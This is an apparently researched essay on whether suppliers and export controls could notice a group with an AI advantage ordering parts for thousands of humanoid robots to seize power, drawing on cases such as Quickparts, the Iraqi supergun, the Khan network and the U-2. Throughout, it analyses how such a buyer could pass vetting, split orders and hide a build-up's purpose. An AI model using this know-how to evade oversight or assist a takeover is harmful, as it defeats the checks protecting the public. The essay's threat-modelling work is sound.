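Customers uploaded or emailed design files to Quickparts. To get quotes from Chinese suppliers, staff in the United States often forwarded the files to an office in Guangzhou. Some of the files contained controlled technology for spacecraft and military electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* treats sending such a file out of the country as an export. Quickparts could therefore break the law while preparing a quote, before anyone had agreed to make the part.

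It also exported files without anyone deliberately sending them abroad, because from December 2014 a server in Germany stored a copy of every Quickparts employee's email, including attachments. BIS counted four violations from this arrangement.

A customer was the first to notice possible violations. On 30 November 2015 it told Quickparts about them and said it had already informed the government. In April 2017 a BIS agent explained the rules to a 3D Systems director, and BIS sent a warning letter the next day, but the exports to China continued until at least February 2018. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports that the State Department learned only later that its own rules had been violated, after a BIS subpoena led the company to investigate itself. Some of the work was for Defense Department and NASA contracts, according to the Department of Justice (2023).

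3D Systems had sold Quickparts by the time it settled with BIS and the State Department in February 2023. It admitted the 19 violations BIS had charged, eight of which concerned metal powder rather than drawings. It agreed to pay BIS about $2.8 million and to have outside consultants audit its export controls twice. BIS also set a three-year export ban but suspended it, and could impose it if the company broke the rules again. The State Department, which alleged 132 violations, set a $20 million penalty and suspended half of it.

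Quickparts had a fast, well-organised way to find out whether a factory could make a part and for how much, but no equally dependable way to check whether the factory was allowed to see the drawing. Other platforms may do much better, especially since the settlement, but they have the same commercial incentive to quote quickly.

### A famous company orders gears

In both cases the law was meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals. Most of the American rules have the same declared purpose, so vetting staff mainly watch for foreign buyers, buyers on restricted lists, disguised buyers and controlled goods. An order for ordinary robot parts from a well-known American AI company to American suppliers would not fall into any of these categories.

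Suppose such a company ordered joints, castings and circuit boards for 10,000 humanoid robots. A supplier using screening software would find a real, well-known business that is on no restricted-party list. The goods would be similar to those the supplier already sold to other customers, and a domestic sale involves no export. The stated end use, warehouse work, would be plausible and might be true. After the Sophgo case, a supplier might wonder whether the order fitted the customer's line of business, but an AI company building robots would not be surprising in 2026.

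The supplier would also vet the company rather than the people running it. If a few executives had gained sole use of the company's best AI, they would still order in the company's name, using its credit and purchasing department. The usual checks would not reveal how power was divided inside the company.

Using foreign suppliers would add paperwork. To get a quotation from a Chinese gear maker, the company would have to send drawings abroad, so it would first need to classify the technology in them under export-control rules. Drawings of ordinary commercial parts would probably need no licence. But many controls set performance limits, which an unusually good design might exceed. The company would then have to apply for a licence, which could take months, or use a domestic supplier.

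Orders for advanced chips would be scrutinised most closely, but the foundry rule favours established American companies. Several of the largest AI developers were on the first approved list, and the others can apply to join it. The November rule also exempts companies with American headquarters, because its purpose is to keep computing power from "certain foreign actors."

A group that kept its programme secret would find it much harder to get suppliers to accept its orders. Vetting staff watch for unknown companies with no trading history that place large orders and explain them vaguely. A group with an AI advantage therefore has a reason to order openly in its own name, although doing so would leave a record with every supplier.

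American rules would make it hard for a Chinese developer to get advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung, but it could buy motors, gears and boards from Chinese factories without an American licence. Chinese suppliers might find a famous Chinese AI company as reassuring as American suppliers would find a famous American one.

These conclusions are inferred from the rules and what they were written to prevent. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a trusted AI company tried to place a worrying order. A cautious supplier could refuse for its own reasons, and one refusal for a scarce part would matter more than many acceptances for common parts such as brackets. Still, supplier acceptance looks like one of the easier conditions for an open programme to meet.

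### Weapons still need licences

One reply is that a group couldn't take over a country with warehouse robots and would eventually need weapons, which the law controls much more strictly. American companies that manufacture military goods must register with the State Department even if they never export anything. Separate laws cover guns and explosives. If an AI company sent a machine shop drawings for a missile fin, the shop would want to see a government contract, and shops that do defence work know to ask for one.

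This is a real obstacle to ordering finished weapons, or parts that have no other purpose, but a much smaller one to ordering general-purpose machines. In Forethought's scenario, the executive's robots make the drones in factories the executive controls. The law would still apply to those drones, but there would no longer be an outside supplier who might refuse to make them or call the authorities.

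Licensing would also offer less protection if the group were part of the government. If a head of state set up the factories, as in Davidson's smaller scenario, the officials who decide on licences would work for the customer. Suppliers would see a lawful defence order, possibly with legal priority over their other work.

Officials can check how a buyer uses goods after delivery, and sometimes do. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought NVIDIA products. Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it requested NVIDIA's sales records. The next month NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice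 Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was unresolved as of November 2026.

The same combination of sales records and visits could in principle work for robots, but an inspector would find nothing wrong until the robots' owner began misusing them.

### What DNA suppliers can see

Companies that make DNA to order have a version of this problem, which biosecurity researchers have studied closely. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from a Washington think tank, explains that suppliers learn from every order who wants the DNA and exactly which sequence they want. Software can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens. For the guide, researchers at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention, down to pipettes, and found none as promising as DNA orders. A supplier can infer almost nothing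 about a buyer's intentions from a pipette order, and most robot parts are more like pipettes than DNA in this respect.

DNA screening still fails often. Companies can choose whether to join the main industry group, whose members commit to checking both orders and customers. In 2025, researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. A 2024 US framework let suppliers simply declare that they screened, and later tests found that some of them did it badly. In June 2026, several countries, including the United States, were considering bills to require screening.

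The guide sets a target of 80% of suppliers screening their orders. Critics of partial screening say that one careless supplier is enough to defeat it. The guide responds that screening can also deter buyers who don't know which suppliers check, and can lead the police to buyers who try and fail. Its main analogy is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

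A stripped-down version of the guide's model shows why reporting matters so much. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that a screening supplier catches a bad order, and r the chance that the authorities stop a buyer after each failed attempt. If the buyer picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until it succeeds or the authorities stop it, its chance of eventually succeeding is

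P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

With e at 90% and r at 50% (invented figures), the results are as follows.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that a persistent buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

If nobody reports failed attempts, r is zero and the buyer can keep trying, so P is 100% unless the screening is perfect. The guide's own model also includes deterrence. In that model, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%. The researchers acknowledge that 80% has no special significance.

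The argument assumes that screening works when suppliers do it. When an AI company orders ordinary robot parts, e is close to zero because the order contains nothing for a supplier to catch. P is then close to 100% even if every machine shop checks every customer. Wider vetting would help catch a disguised buyer or an order for a controlled part, but it would not do much to stop this customer.

Campaigners for DNA screening also have fewer companies to persuade. The world has about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, around 70% of them in China, the United States and the EU. The United States alone has more than 80 times that many machine shops, and few of them have anyone whose main job is vetting customers.

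### Reporting unusual orders

Stronger vetting could mean suppliers reporting odd orders to a government, or sharing records so that someone can see a pattern across many orders. For DNA, Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends both notifying law enforcement and creating a central system to detect dangerous combinations of orders. The IFP guide also suggests a shared credential, so that researchers prove their legitimacy once instead of to every supplier.

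Checking identities has become cheap. In a study cited by the guide, a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. The human check would add 7 to 20% to the cost of a typical DNA order of $70 to $210, which is enough to put off a supplier with thin margins. For Xometry's average buyer, it would add about 0.2% to the cost of a year's purchases. Finding out what the parts are for would cost far more, because it takes an engineer's time and usually the customer's help.

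False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Suppose that one of Xometry's 81,821 active buyers is dangerous, and that a check wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Investigators would have to look into more than 800 innocent customers to find the dangerous one, and they might still miss it. DNA suppliers already complain of many false positives that need expensive human review, even though they have lists of dangerous sequences to work from, which makers of ordinary parts such as brackets do not.

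Pooling order records would also put confidentiality at risk. Many customers use contract manufacturers on the understanding that nobody else will see their designs, and some divide work among suppliers so that none of them can copy the whole product. A database of everyone's orders would be worth stealing, because it would show what each company was about to launch. Suppliers that shared such data directly might also face problems under competition law. An independent body could hold the records and release only alerts, but customers would have to trust it, and small shops would have to send it their data.

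Reporting looks more practical where there are few suppliers and the orders reveal more. BIS chose foundries for its quarterly reports because only a few can make the most advanced chips, so a few companies can report on many designers. Makers of precision reducers might be another candidate. Even 50,000 humanoids would take about a tenth of the world's reducer output. Requiring reducer makers to report very large orders would affect few customers, and it would be hard to build a large humanoid force without triggering a report.

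Someone would still need to read the reports and decide what to do about them. Most would concern companies like Tesla or UBTech that have already announced their plans. But some reports could reveal a secret build-up, or show that an AI company was ordering far more joints than its public plans required. That would be a good reason to question the company, which a gear maker with a valuable new customer is unlikely to do on its own.

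## What production knowledge do suppliers gain?

An order can reveal a product's design, the method of making it and its purpose. The customer has to share the design, because nobody can make a part without it. A gear maker, for example, receives drawings of the gears when it quotes for a large order. The supplier works out much of the method itself, and so gains production knowledge, which means knowing how to make a thing reliably and cheaply. It may also be able to guess the product's purpose, but not from the drawings alone.

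### What the files show

A drawing of a machined part gives its dimensions, material, surface finish and tolerances. The tolerances are often the most informative, because precision costs money and designers ask for it only where it matters. If one hole in an otherwise rough block has to be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, it probably holds a bearing. A ring of four bolt holes may match a motor in a public catalogue. The drawing doesn't show the rest of the machine, or the reason a wall is 4 mm thick. Perhaps a 3 mm wall cracked in testing, or perhaps nobody tried one. Someone copying the part who wanted to make it lighter would have to find out whether a thinner wall holds.

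What a supplier learns also depends on the type of file. Design software usually saves a part as a series of steps, sometimes with formulas that link one dimension to another, so a supplier with the original file can see how the designer built the model. The neutral formats that firms use to exchange models normally keep only the final shape.

The maker of a bare circuit board gets an image of each copper layer and a list of holes. These show all the wiring but not what most of the components are. The contract manufacturer that solders on the components also gets the parts list and a file giving each component's position. With all of these files, a competent engineer could redraw the circuit diagram, probably in days or weeks for a moderately complicated board.

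The parts list is short but reveals a lot, because most catalogue numbers lead to a public data sheet. The processor and memory show how much computing the robot can do on board, and the current ratings of the motor drivers show roughly how strong its joints are. With the prices and the size of the order, the supplier can also estimate what the robot costs to make. A custom chip reveals less, because it is listed only under the customer's own part number.

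A chip layout is the most complete of these files and the hardest to read. It contains the outline of every transistor and wire, so in principle the foundry could copy the chip from it. Software can turn the outlines back into a list of transistors and their connections, and an engineer can easily spot regular blocks such as memory. Working out what billions of transistors do together is much harder without the designer's source code, which describes the chip's functions in a form people can read.

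None of these files has to include the software that makes the robot useful, or its model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training that determine how it behaves. The factory needs only a simple program to test the joints and sensors, and the customer can install the rest after delivery. If the group's advantage is an AI that controls robots unusually well, its suppliers could build all 10,000 bodies without ever having a copy of that AI.

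Anyone who gets hold of a finished robot can take it apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's processor. But drawings are better than a dismantled robot, because a drawing of a shaft gives the whole range of sizes that will work, not just the size of one shaft. If the group kept its robots for its own use, outsiders would rarely get one to dismantle, so suppliers would probably be the main source of leaks.

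### Who learns the method

A machinist who receives a drawing has to decide how to clamp the metal, which cutter to use and what order to make the cuts in. A thin part may spring out of shape when the clamp comes off, so the shop learns to take a light final cut. A moulding firm learns how long to let a case cool before ejecting it. This knowledge ends up in machine programs, set-up notes and people's memories. The customer usually owns the drawing and often the tooling, but the supplier will probably keep the programs and settings unless the contract covers them.

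Engineers often describe the gains from practice with a learning curve, in which each doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by a fixed fraction r. If the first unit takes h₁ hours, then unit n takes

h(n) = h₁ × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Suppose the first robot takes 100 hours to assemble and r is 15%. Making 10,000 robots means doubling total output about 13.3 times, so the last robot takes about 12 hours. If the customer then brought the work in-house, it would have the same drawings as the supplier, but its first robots might take much closer to 100 hours than to 12.

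A customer can go for years without learning to make its own product. In the Harvard Business Review article *When Your Contract Manufacturer Becomes Your Competitor*, Arruñada and Vázquez (2006) note that at some companies, no worker ever touches the products the company sells. Such a company depends on its supplier, which gives the supplier bargaining power later.

Knowledge flows the other way when the design is so new that the supplier can't make it either. For example, Patrick McGee, a former Financial Times reporter and author of *Apple in China* (2025), told ChinaTalk that Apple's tooling engineers didn't think they could build even one of the first translucent iMacs in a laboratory. One problem was that the case's horizontal pinstripes ran the wrong way for the mould. Apple experimented for months and brought in outside specialists before its designers changed the stripes.

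Apple also changed the iPhone's screen from plastic to glass between announcing the phone in January 2007 and releasing it. By McGee's account, one Taiwanese supplier made the touch-sensitive circuitry and another firm, Lens Technology, learned to cut, shape and temper the glass, while an Apple engineer slept on the factory floor. The work left the suppliers with production lines and staff that could make more of these screens.

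An AI-advantaged group might keep more of the production knowledge than an ordinary customer does. Its AI, rather than the supplier, could choose the cutters and clamping, monitor the results through cameras and machine data, and record what worked. The supplier would have to allow this, and its workers would still learn a lot from making thousands of parts. Simulation would probably have predicted the iMac's stripes, since the physics of moulding is well understood. It is less clear that software could replace an engineer who sleeps at the factory.

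### Suppliers that became competitors

Some suppliers do become the competitors that Teece warned about. SupplyChainBrain's *When Your Supplier Becomes Your Competitor* (2015) names Sony, Samsung and HTC as companies that started by making things for others. Shanghai Automotive (SAIC) followed the same route in cars. It learned the business by producing for Volkswagen and General Motors, and by 2009 it had begun selling its own cars in Europe and North America, according to Arruñada (2009), in *Is the Future in Contract Manufacturing?*

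SAIC also bought the drawings for three Rover models from the bankrupt British firm MG Rover. This suggests building other companies' cars had taught SAIC more about production than design.

Famous examples make the danger look greater than it is, because few people remember the suppliers that tried to compete with their customers and failed. Brian Wu, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan who studied the question with Zhixi Wan, expects most attempts to fail. He says in *When a supplier becomes a competitor* (2015) that the move is costly and has no guaranteed payoff, and that a customer may be able to pay a supplier enough to stay out. Wan and Wu's paper is a theory of how customers and suppliers divide the profit, so it doesn't estimate how often these attempts fail.

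*Learning by Supplying* (Alcacer and Oxley, 2014) studies what helps a supplier develop its own technology, using a new dataset that follows supply relationships in the mobile phone industry over time. By the time of the study, many suppliers, often in emerging economies, were making entire products instead of single components. A firm that makes the whole phone can see how the parts work together, unlike one that makes only screws or screens.

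How much design work the supplier does probably matters too. McGee contrasts Foxconn, which stuck to manufacturing, with Taiwanese original design manufacturers such as Quanta and Inventec, which took over research and design from Western brands. Taiwanese firms of this second kind eventually began selling computers under their own names, and they could give scarce parts to their own brands first. Apple, which wanted to do its own design, avoided this problem by using Foxconn.

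Like Apple, a group with an AI advantage would bring its suppliers a finished design. The suppliers would have less chance to learn how to design a robot, but they could still use what they learned about production to serve the group's rivals.

### What Apple taught its suppliers

McGee says Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, accepted thin profits from Apple because Apple's engineers were, in effect, training his staff for free. Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod, told McGee that he would return to a factory and not recognise anyone. Gou had moved the engineers Apple had trained to work for other customers, such as Dell, and given Apple a new group to teach.

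McGee argues that this happened on an enormous scale. Planet Money's *How Apple turbocharged China's development* (2025) reports some of the book's figures. Apple made nothing in mainland China in 1999 and nearly everything there by 2009. By 2012 it owned $7.3 billion of machinery in the country, all of it in other companies' factories. According to internal documents, it was investing $55 billion a year in China by 2015, not counting the components in its products. McGee also cites Apple's estimate that it had trained at least 28 million workers since 2008.

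The last figure is a misleading measure of production knowledge. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2024) gives the same number for people trained on their workplace rights at suppliers in every country, as 9to5Mac pointed out when it covered the book. Apple counted about 7 million people in technical training, professional development and "enrichment courses", and only about 25,000 in its programme for automation technicians. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026) raised the totals to 33 million for rights training and 10 million for the technical, professional and enrichment courses.

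But the smaller numbers don't refute McGee either, because his most important claim is about teaching that Apple didn't report as courses. He describes American engineers standing beside a production line and correcting people through interpreters. United Airlines accidentally revealed in 2019 that 50 Apple engineers were flying first class from San Francisco every day.

McGee's critics mostly dispute how much credit Apple deserves. Apple told Vanity Fair that the book was "full of inaccuracies", according to *Apple in China* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The wiki also describes a review by the manufacturing observer Chen Jing, who thinks the $55 billion figure is too high and that McGee underrates what China could already do. *Did Tim Cook Create China's Manufacturing Dominance?*, by the reporter Liang-rong Chen, argues that Apple invested most deeply in Taiwanese suppliers, and that many of China's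 strongest technology companies grew out of Shenzhen's smartphone industry instead.

McGee may give Apple too much credit because of whom he interviewed. He spoke to more than 200 people, and more than 90% of them had worked at Apple, according to a Vanity Fair article quoted by Tsai in *Apple in China*. They would know what Apple taught its suppliers, but perhaps not how much those suppliers had learned from others. Still, Fadell's story shows that a supplier can pass on a customer's lessons within months, whoever built Chinese industry, and Foxconn is one of the Taiwanese suppliers that Chen has in mind.

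How much a supplier learns also depends on how much it already knows. When Apple worked with Sony, an Apple operations executive concluded after five minutes in Japan that Apple had nothing to teach there. A group with much better AI than anyone else might have something to teach even its best suppliers.

### Ways to protect a design

A confidentiality agreement is the easiest protection to arrange. It takes days or weeks to negotiate and doesn't affect the quality of the parts. It can forbid a supplier from showing a drawing to anyone else or using it for other work. It can't easily stop workers from using skills they gained on the job, such as polishing aluminium, for other customers, so it wouldn't have done much about Fadell's missing engineers. The customer also has to discover and prove a breach, and a court may not award damages until the design is long out of date.

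Dividing the work among suppliers hides more. If one shop makes the thigh, another the knee and a third the control board, none of them has the whole robot. This need not take longer, because the shops can work in parallel, but the slowest one sets the pace. The greater cost is in quality. Suppose five parts fit end to end and each may be up to 0.1 mm too long or too short. In the worst case, the assembly is out by 0.5 mm. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the total will nearly always be within

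√5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22 mm

But if each shop aims for the long end of its range, the errors add up, and the joint sticks even though every part passes inspection. One shop making all five parts would probably notice that afternoon, but with five separate shops, the customer may not find out until it assembles the first samples. Another round of samples takes six to nine weeks.

Suppliers that don't know how their part fits into the product also give worse advice. A shop can't suggest replacing two brackets with one if it has only seen one of the brackets. Arruñada and Vázquez think that a customer sharing sensitive designs needs a close, trusting relationship with its manufacturer, but not so close that the manufacturer loses touch with the market and with what other customers contribute. A customer that rents capacity also gets the manufacturer's experience with other firms' products, so the group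 would benefit from the same leakage of knowledge between customers that it feared.

Giving the same part to two suppliers protects the customer if one fails, but twice as many firms learn the design, which is the opposite effect of dividing the robot into parts. According to 9to5Mac's account of McGee's book, Apple trained many more Chinese manufacturers than it needed, to avoid depending on any one of them. With two suppliers, each also gets less practice. On the learning curve above, if two factories split the 10,000 robots, each goes through one fewer doubling of output, so the last robots take about 18% more labour than they would in a single factory.

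Doing final assembly in-house keeps the complete product away from suppliers, but it brings back much of the work that renting was supposed to avoid. Based on the plans for RoboFab, making 10,000 robots a year would take about 500 people, and a new workforce would need its own ramp-up period.

In a lighter version, the contract manufacturer would build almost everything, and the group would fit the main processor and load the software privately. If that took half an hour per robot (an invented figure), 10,000 robots would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half people working for a year. A million would take 250 people. Quality control would be weaker because the factory could never test a complete robot. It might ship thousands with a faulty connection to the processor before anyone noticed, and the two sides would then argue over who was responsible.

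Chip production can instead be divided by layer. The transistors are at the bottom of a chip, and most of the wiring is in layers above them. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and another adds the rest, so the first never has the full circuit. But an engineer at the first foundry could guess many of the missing connections, because design software puts connected transistors close together to keep the wires short.

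Split manufacturing would waste few chips at this scale. If the handover ruined 5% of them (another invented figure), 10,000 robots would need 53 wafers instead of 50. Finding two willing foundries would be a bigger problem. Foundries guard against contamination and have little reason to accept another company's half-finished wafers, or to guarantee chips they only partly made. The engineers would also have to reconcile two sets of design rules, and the wafers would wait in two queues. Catalogue processors, already the faster choice, would avoid these problems if the group kept its secrets in the software.

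### Would the group care?

An ordinary hardware company fears copying because it needs years of sales to recover its costs. A group that expected to have a better robot soon would have less to fear, even though its supplier would already have the tools and could quickly start making extra units.

The phone industry suggests that catching up fully takes much longer. Internet Governance Project's *A review of Apple in China* (2025) accepts that China received a huge transfer of knowledge. But it dates the first Chinese smartphones competitive with Apple's to about 2020, some 13 years after the first iPhone, and says they still depended on American chips and software. A robot programme that lasted a year or two would end long before suppliers caught up at that pace. This is less reassuring if the suppliers also have good AI, which could help them understand and improve on a design much faster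 than Chinese phone makers did.

A leaked design could also matter after the group had replaced it with a better one, because robots already delivered would keep their original batteries, radios and motors. Anyone who later had to stop those robots could learn their weak points from an old parts list.

The group would have more reason to worry about suppliers learning its production methods than its designs. McGee said of Apple on the podcast 3 Takeaways that "owning the process is more important than owning the technology." A new hand design may be out of date by the next version, but a faster way to cut gear teeth would be useful for every later robot, including those made by other companies.

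Suppose the group's AI invented a process that doubled the number of planetary reducers a factory could make. A gear maker that can now supply 50,000 robots a year could then supply 100,000. But a million robots would need twice as many reducers as the world now produces, so the group would have to teach the process to every maker in the world and buy everything they made.

In practice the gear makers would keep other customers, who would get cheaper gears too. The group could try to hide the process inside machines it owned, as Apple owned the machines in its suppliers' factories, and not tell the workers who loaded the metal how the cutting worked. But then it would have to pay for the machines and have someone build them, and that builder would learn the process instead.

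## Can suppliers tell what an order is for?

Drawings rarely show what a customer wants a part for, so keeping a product's purpose secret is a separate problem from keeping its design secret. A journalist who learns that a company is building a private army can report it without seeing any drawings. A group that planned to misuse its robots would therefore care much more about hiding their purpose than their design.

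Export rules require some suppliers to ask about end use, but the answer comes from the customer. A supplier that doubts the answer has to look for clues in the order itself.

### Clues in an order

Materials and tolerances are the most technical clues. A customer that pays for a stronger alloy or a finer finish than the stated use requires may have another use in mind, but more often its engineer is being overcautious.

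Test requirements can reveal more, because they describe the conditions in which the product must work. In the mid-1950s, the instrument maker Kollman received an order for altimeters calibrated to 80,000 feet, though its own went only to 45,000. People there immediately found this odd. The altimeters were for the U-2, a secret American spy plane.

The quantity ordered gives a rough idea of how many machines the customer is building. The delivery address may not match the stated use, although many honest orders go to warehouses or trading companies that send the goods on. The part itself may not suit that use, but only a supplier that knows the trade will notice. A firm that often makes pressure vessels can recognise an odd one, while a general machine shop probably can't.

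Experts can misread all of these clues. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials described the country's attempts to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme (Albright, 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*). They thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium at high speed to enrich it. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that artillery rockets were the best explanation. In a similar dispute, nuclear researchers saw an Iranian attempt to buy 100,000 ring-shaped magnets from China as a sign that Iran might be planning to expand enrichment, but others disagreed (Common Dreams, 2013).

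Several weak clues together can make a strong one. If the clues are independent, then

odds after the clues = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

where each L is how many times likelier a clue is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose that one in 10,000 orders for large steel tubes is for a gun (all the figures in this example are invented). A gun maker is four times as likely as other customers to be vague about the use, and five times as likely to change the steel. Together, those clues raise the chance of a gun to about 0.2%, which is hardly worth a phone call. If the customer also asks for aiming equipment, and a gun maker is 100 times as likely to do that, the chance rises to about 17%. British officials once received clues very like these.

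### Steel tubes for Iraq

In 1988 Saddam Hussein's government gave the artillery designer Gerald Bull $25 million to start work on an enormous gun, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein's Failed "Supergun"*. Two British steel firms, Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters, took orders for parts for the gun that the customer described as petrochemical piping.

The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) prints extracts from Sir Richard Scott's public inquiry into the affair, including a July 1988 Security Service note about a firm, apparently Walter Somers. Bull's company had asked the firm for two steel tubes, both 605 mm across, one 6 metres long and the other 12. The firm was suspicious, partly because the customer didn't explain who or what the tubes were for, and it told defence intelligence. A defence ministry scientist thought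 the tubes were probably pressure vessels or gun barrels.

Sir Hal Miller, an MP, and Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers also took the firm's concerns to the trade and defence ministries in June 1988. A minister told Parliament that Miller approached the ministries because the specification had changed (Hansard, 1990).

The supplier had noticed the problem and reported it, but the government let the order go ahead. The defence ministry advised that it could not establish any military application, according to Hansard (1992), and the trade ministry told both firms that they didn't need export licences. When Walter Somers reported that someone had approached it about aiming equipment, the trade ministry said it would refuse a licence for that equipment. The ministry took no further action because it saw no connection with any other order, according to Hansard (1990).

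Officials had made such connections hard to see. The trade ministry involved the defence ministry in Walter Somers's enquiry but not in Forgemasters', according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990). Scott found that the trade ministry had kept no written record of what Miller and Bayliss told it, or of the advice it gave Walter Somers, so its licensing staff couldn't link the two firms' orders. The Independent reported that the official who should have read the intelligence reports at times couldn't, because he was still waiting for security clearance.

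British intelligence knew about an Iraqi long-range gun by September 1989, but customs officers didn't stop any of the tubes until 10 April 1990, when they detained eight at Teesport. That was about 22 months after a supplier first raised the alarm, and 44 other pieces had already gone to Iraq. Defence experts examined the tubes together with the firms' documents and recognised parts of a gun that the trade secretary described as "of a scale outside anything previously experienced" (Hansard, 1990).

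The government maintained in Hansard (1992) that until March 1990 it had thought the pipes had no military purpose. But Scott concluded, according to The Independent, that the trade ministry had known of possible military implications since June 1988. He also called the gun "an almost unbelievable concept", and officials may have been slow to recognise its purpose partly because nobody had seen a gun like it before.

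Walter Somers got little credit for its warning. In May 1990, an MP complained that the police were holding people from the firm even though it had asked for clearance and received it (Hansard, 1990). The criminal case over the gun ended that November when the charges were withdrawn (Hansard, 1992). Another supplier might have concluded from this that it was safer not to ask.

### Aluminium parts for Libya

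In the late 1990s Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. Each centrifuge had roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*). Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian machine shop with about 30 permanent staff, did some of the work.

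SCOPE made 14 types of aluminium component, according to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). The order was worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million), and the factory sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The network had placed a consultant in the factory who guarded the drawings, which the staff took for ordinary protection of trade secrets. His secrecy was only weak evidence of wrongdoing, because legitimate customers also guard their drawings.

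The police concluded that SCOPE's managers hadn't known what the parts were for. This conclusion calls for some caution because the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*. But workers said the same thing to reporters who were allowed into the factory (Taipei Times, 2004). The police also showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, who found it hard to confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge. The country's nuclear licensing board wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". These specialists also worked for the Malaysian state, but most engineers would struggle to identify a plain aluminium ring from a photograph.

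The quantities were a better clue. The police list of parts seized on their way to Libya has about 25,400 items of nine types, with exactly 2,208 items in each of three types. That suggests matching sets for 2,208 identical machines. It doesn't identify the machines, but it would have been a good reason to ask why an oil company needed so many.

Intelligence agencies, rather than anyone at SCOPE, exposed the order. The agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. The CIA had penetrated the factory, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. The consultant's family, the Tinners, helped the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, break up the network, although the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report* warns that accounts often exaggerate the family's role. In October 2003 the American and British governments had a ship carrying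 the parts diverted to Italy, where officials seized five containers. The CIA and MI6 told the Malaysian police about this the following month.

The Malaysian police believed that some suppliers in the network, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, knew their components could be for centrifuges but kept supplying them anyway. A supplier that works out what an order is for may still fill it for the money.

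### A lawful secret at Lockheed

Lockheed, the U-2's main supplier, knew what it was building. President Eisenhower approved the plane in November 1954 to photograph the Soviet Union from above the reach of Soviet fighters, and the CIA hired Lockheed to make it. Lockheed's chief designer, Kelly Johnson, took engineers off other projects but couldn't tell their supervisors why. The first U-2 flew in August 1955. Lockheed built 20 for just under $19 million, which the CIA paid from funds with almost no outside oversight, according to the National Security Archive.

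Outsiders saw signs of the U-2 programme without understanding them. Shell made a special fuel for the plane from ingredients it normally used in Flit, a fly spray, which caused a nationwide shortage of Flit. Airline pilots reported UFOs when they saw sunlight on a U-2's wings, far higher than they thought anyone could fly. The U-2 and a later spy plane account for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s and most of the 1960s.

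In 1956 the US government announced that the U-2 existed but said it was for weather research. From then on only the plane's purpose was secret, much as it would be for a group that built robots openly and planned to misuse them. The weather story lasted until May 1960, five and a half years into the programme, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and produced its pilot alive. The plane's use exposed its purpose long after the factory had built it.

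Lockheed's work was easier to keep secret because it was legal. Its workers had no crime to report, and they could have gone to prison for talking. Someone who discovered preparations for a coup would have good reason to tell the authorities, unless the authorities had placed the order themselves.

### From parts to thousands of machines

All three projects depended on a state for money or protection. Iraq paid for the gun. Khan was a national hero who controlled a vital part of Pakistan's nuclear programme, so his government denied American accusations and hesitated to arrest him. A US president backed the U-2. A private group would have to find its own money and would probably have less protection if anyone became suspicious.

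Two of the projects were also small. One involved 52 pieces, counting the eight tubes seized at Teesport and the 44 earlier pieces, and the CIA's first order was for 20 planes. Only Khan's network tried to supply thousands of complete machines in secret, and it collapsed before delivering enough parts to build even one machine from the order. Libya had received none of the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes at the heart of a centrifuge. The seized ship carried about 2.5% of the million parts needed. Albright and Hinderstein think that Libya could have been enriching significant amounts of uranium by late in the decade if nobody had exposed the network, so the failure doesn't prove that such an order is impossible, but there is no known case of one succeeding.

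Complete machines are harder to disguise than parts. A contract manufacturer that assembles 10,000 humanoids knows what they are, and testing them shows how much they can lift and how long their batteries last. Final assembly and testing of a purpose-built weapon would probably reveal what it is for. But if a humanoid is tested by stacking boxes, the factory learns only that it can stack boxes, not what the buyer plans to do with it.

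Suppliers would keep learning about the robots after delivery from orders for spare parts. If a robot's hands lasted six months (an invented figure), 10,000 robots would need about 40,000 replacement hands a year. The hand maker would know roughly how many robots were working and how hard, whatever the customer told it. Repairs also need people, unless the robots can repair each other. The U-2 programme planned for five Lockheed support staff per aircraft. A spy plane needs far more care than a warehouse robot, but even one technician for every 50 robots would mean 200 people who regularly saw what the robots did.

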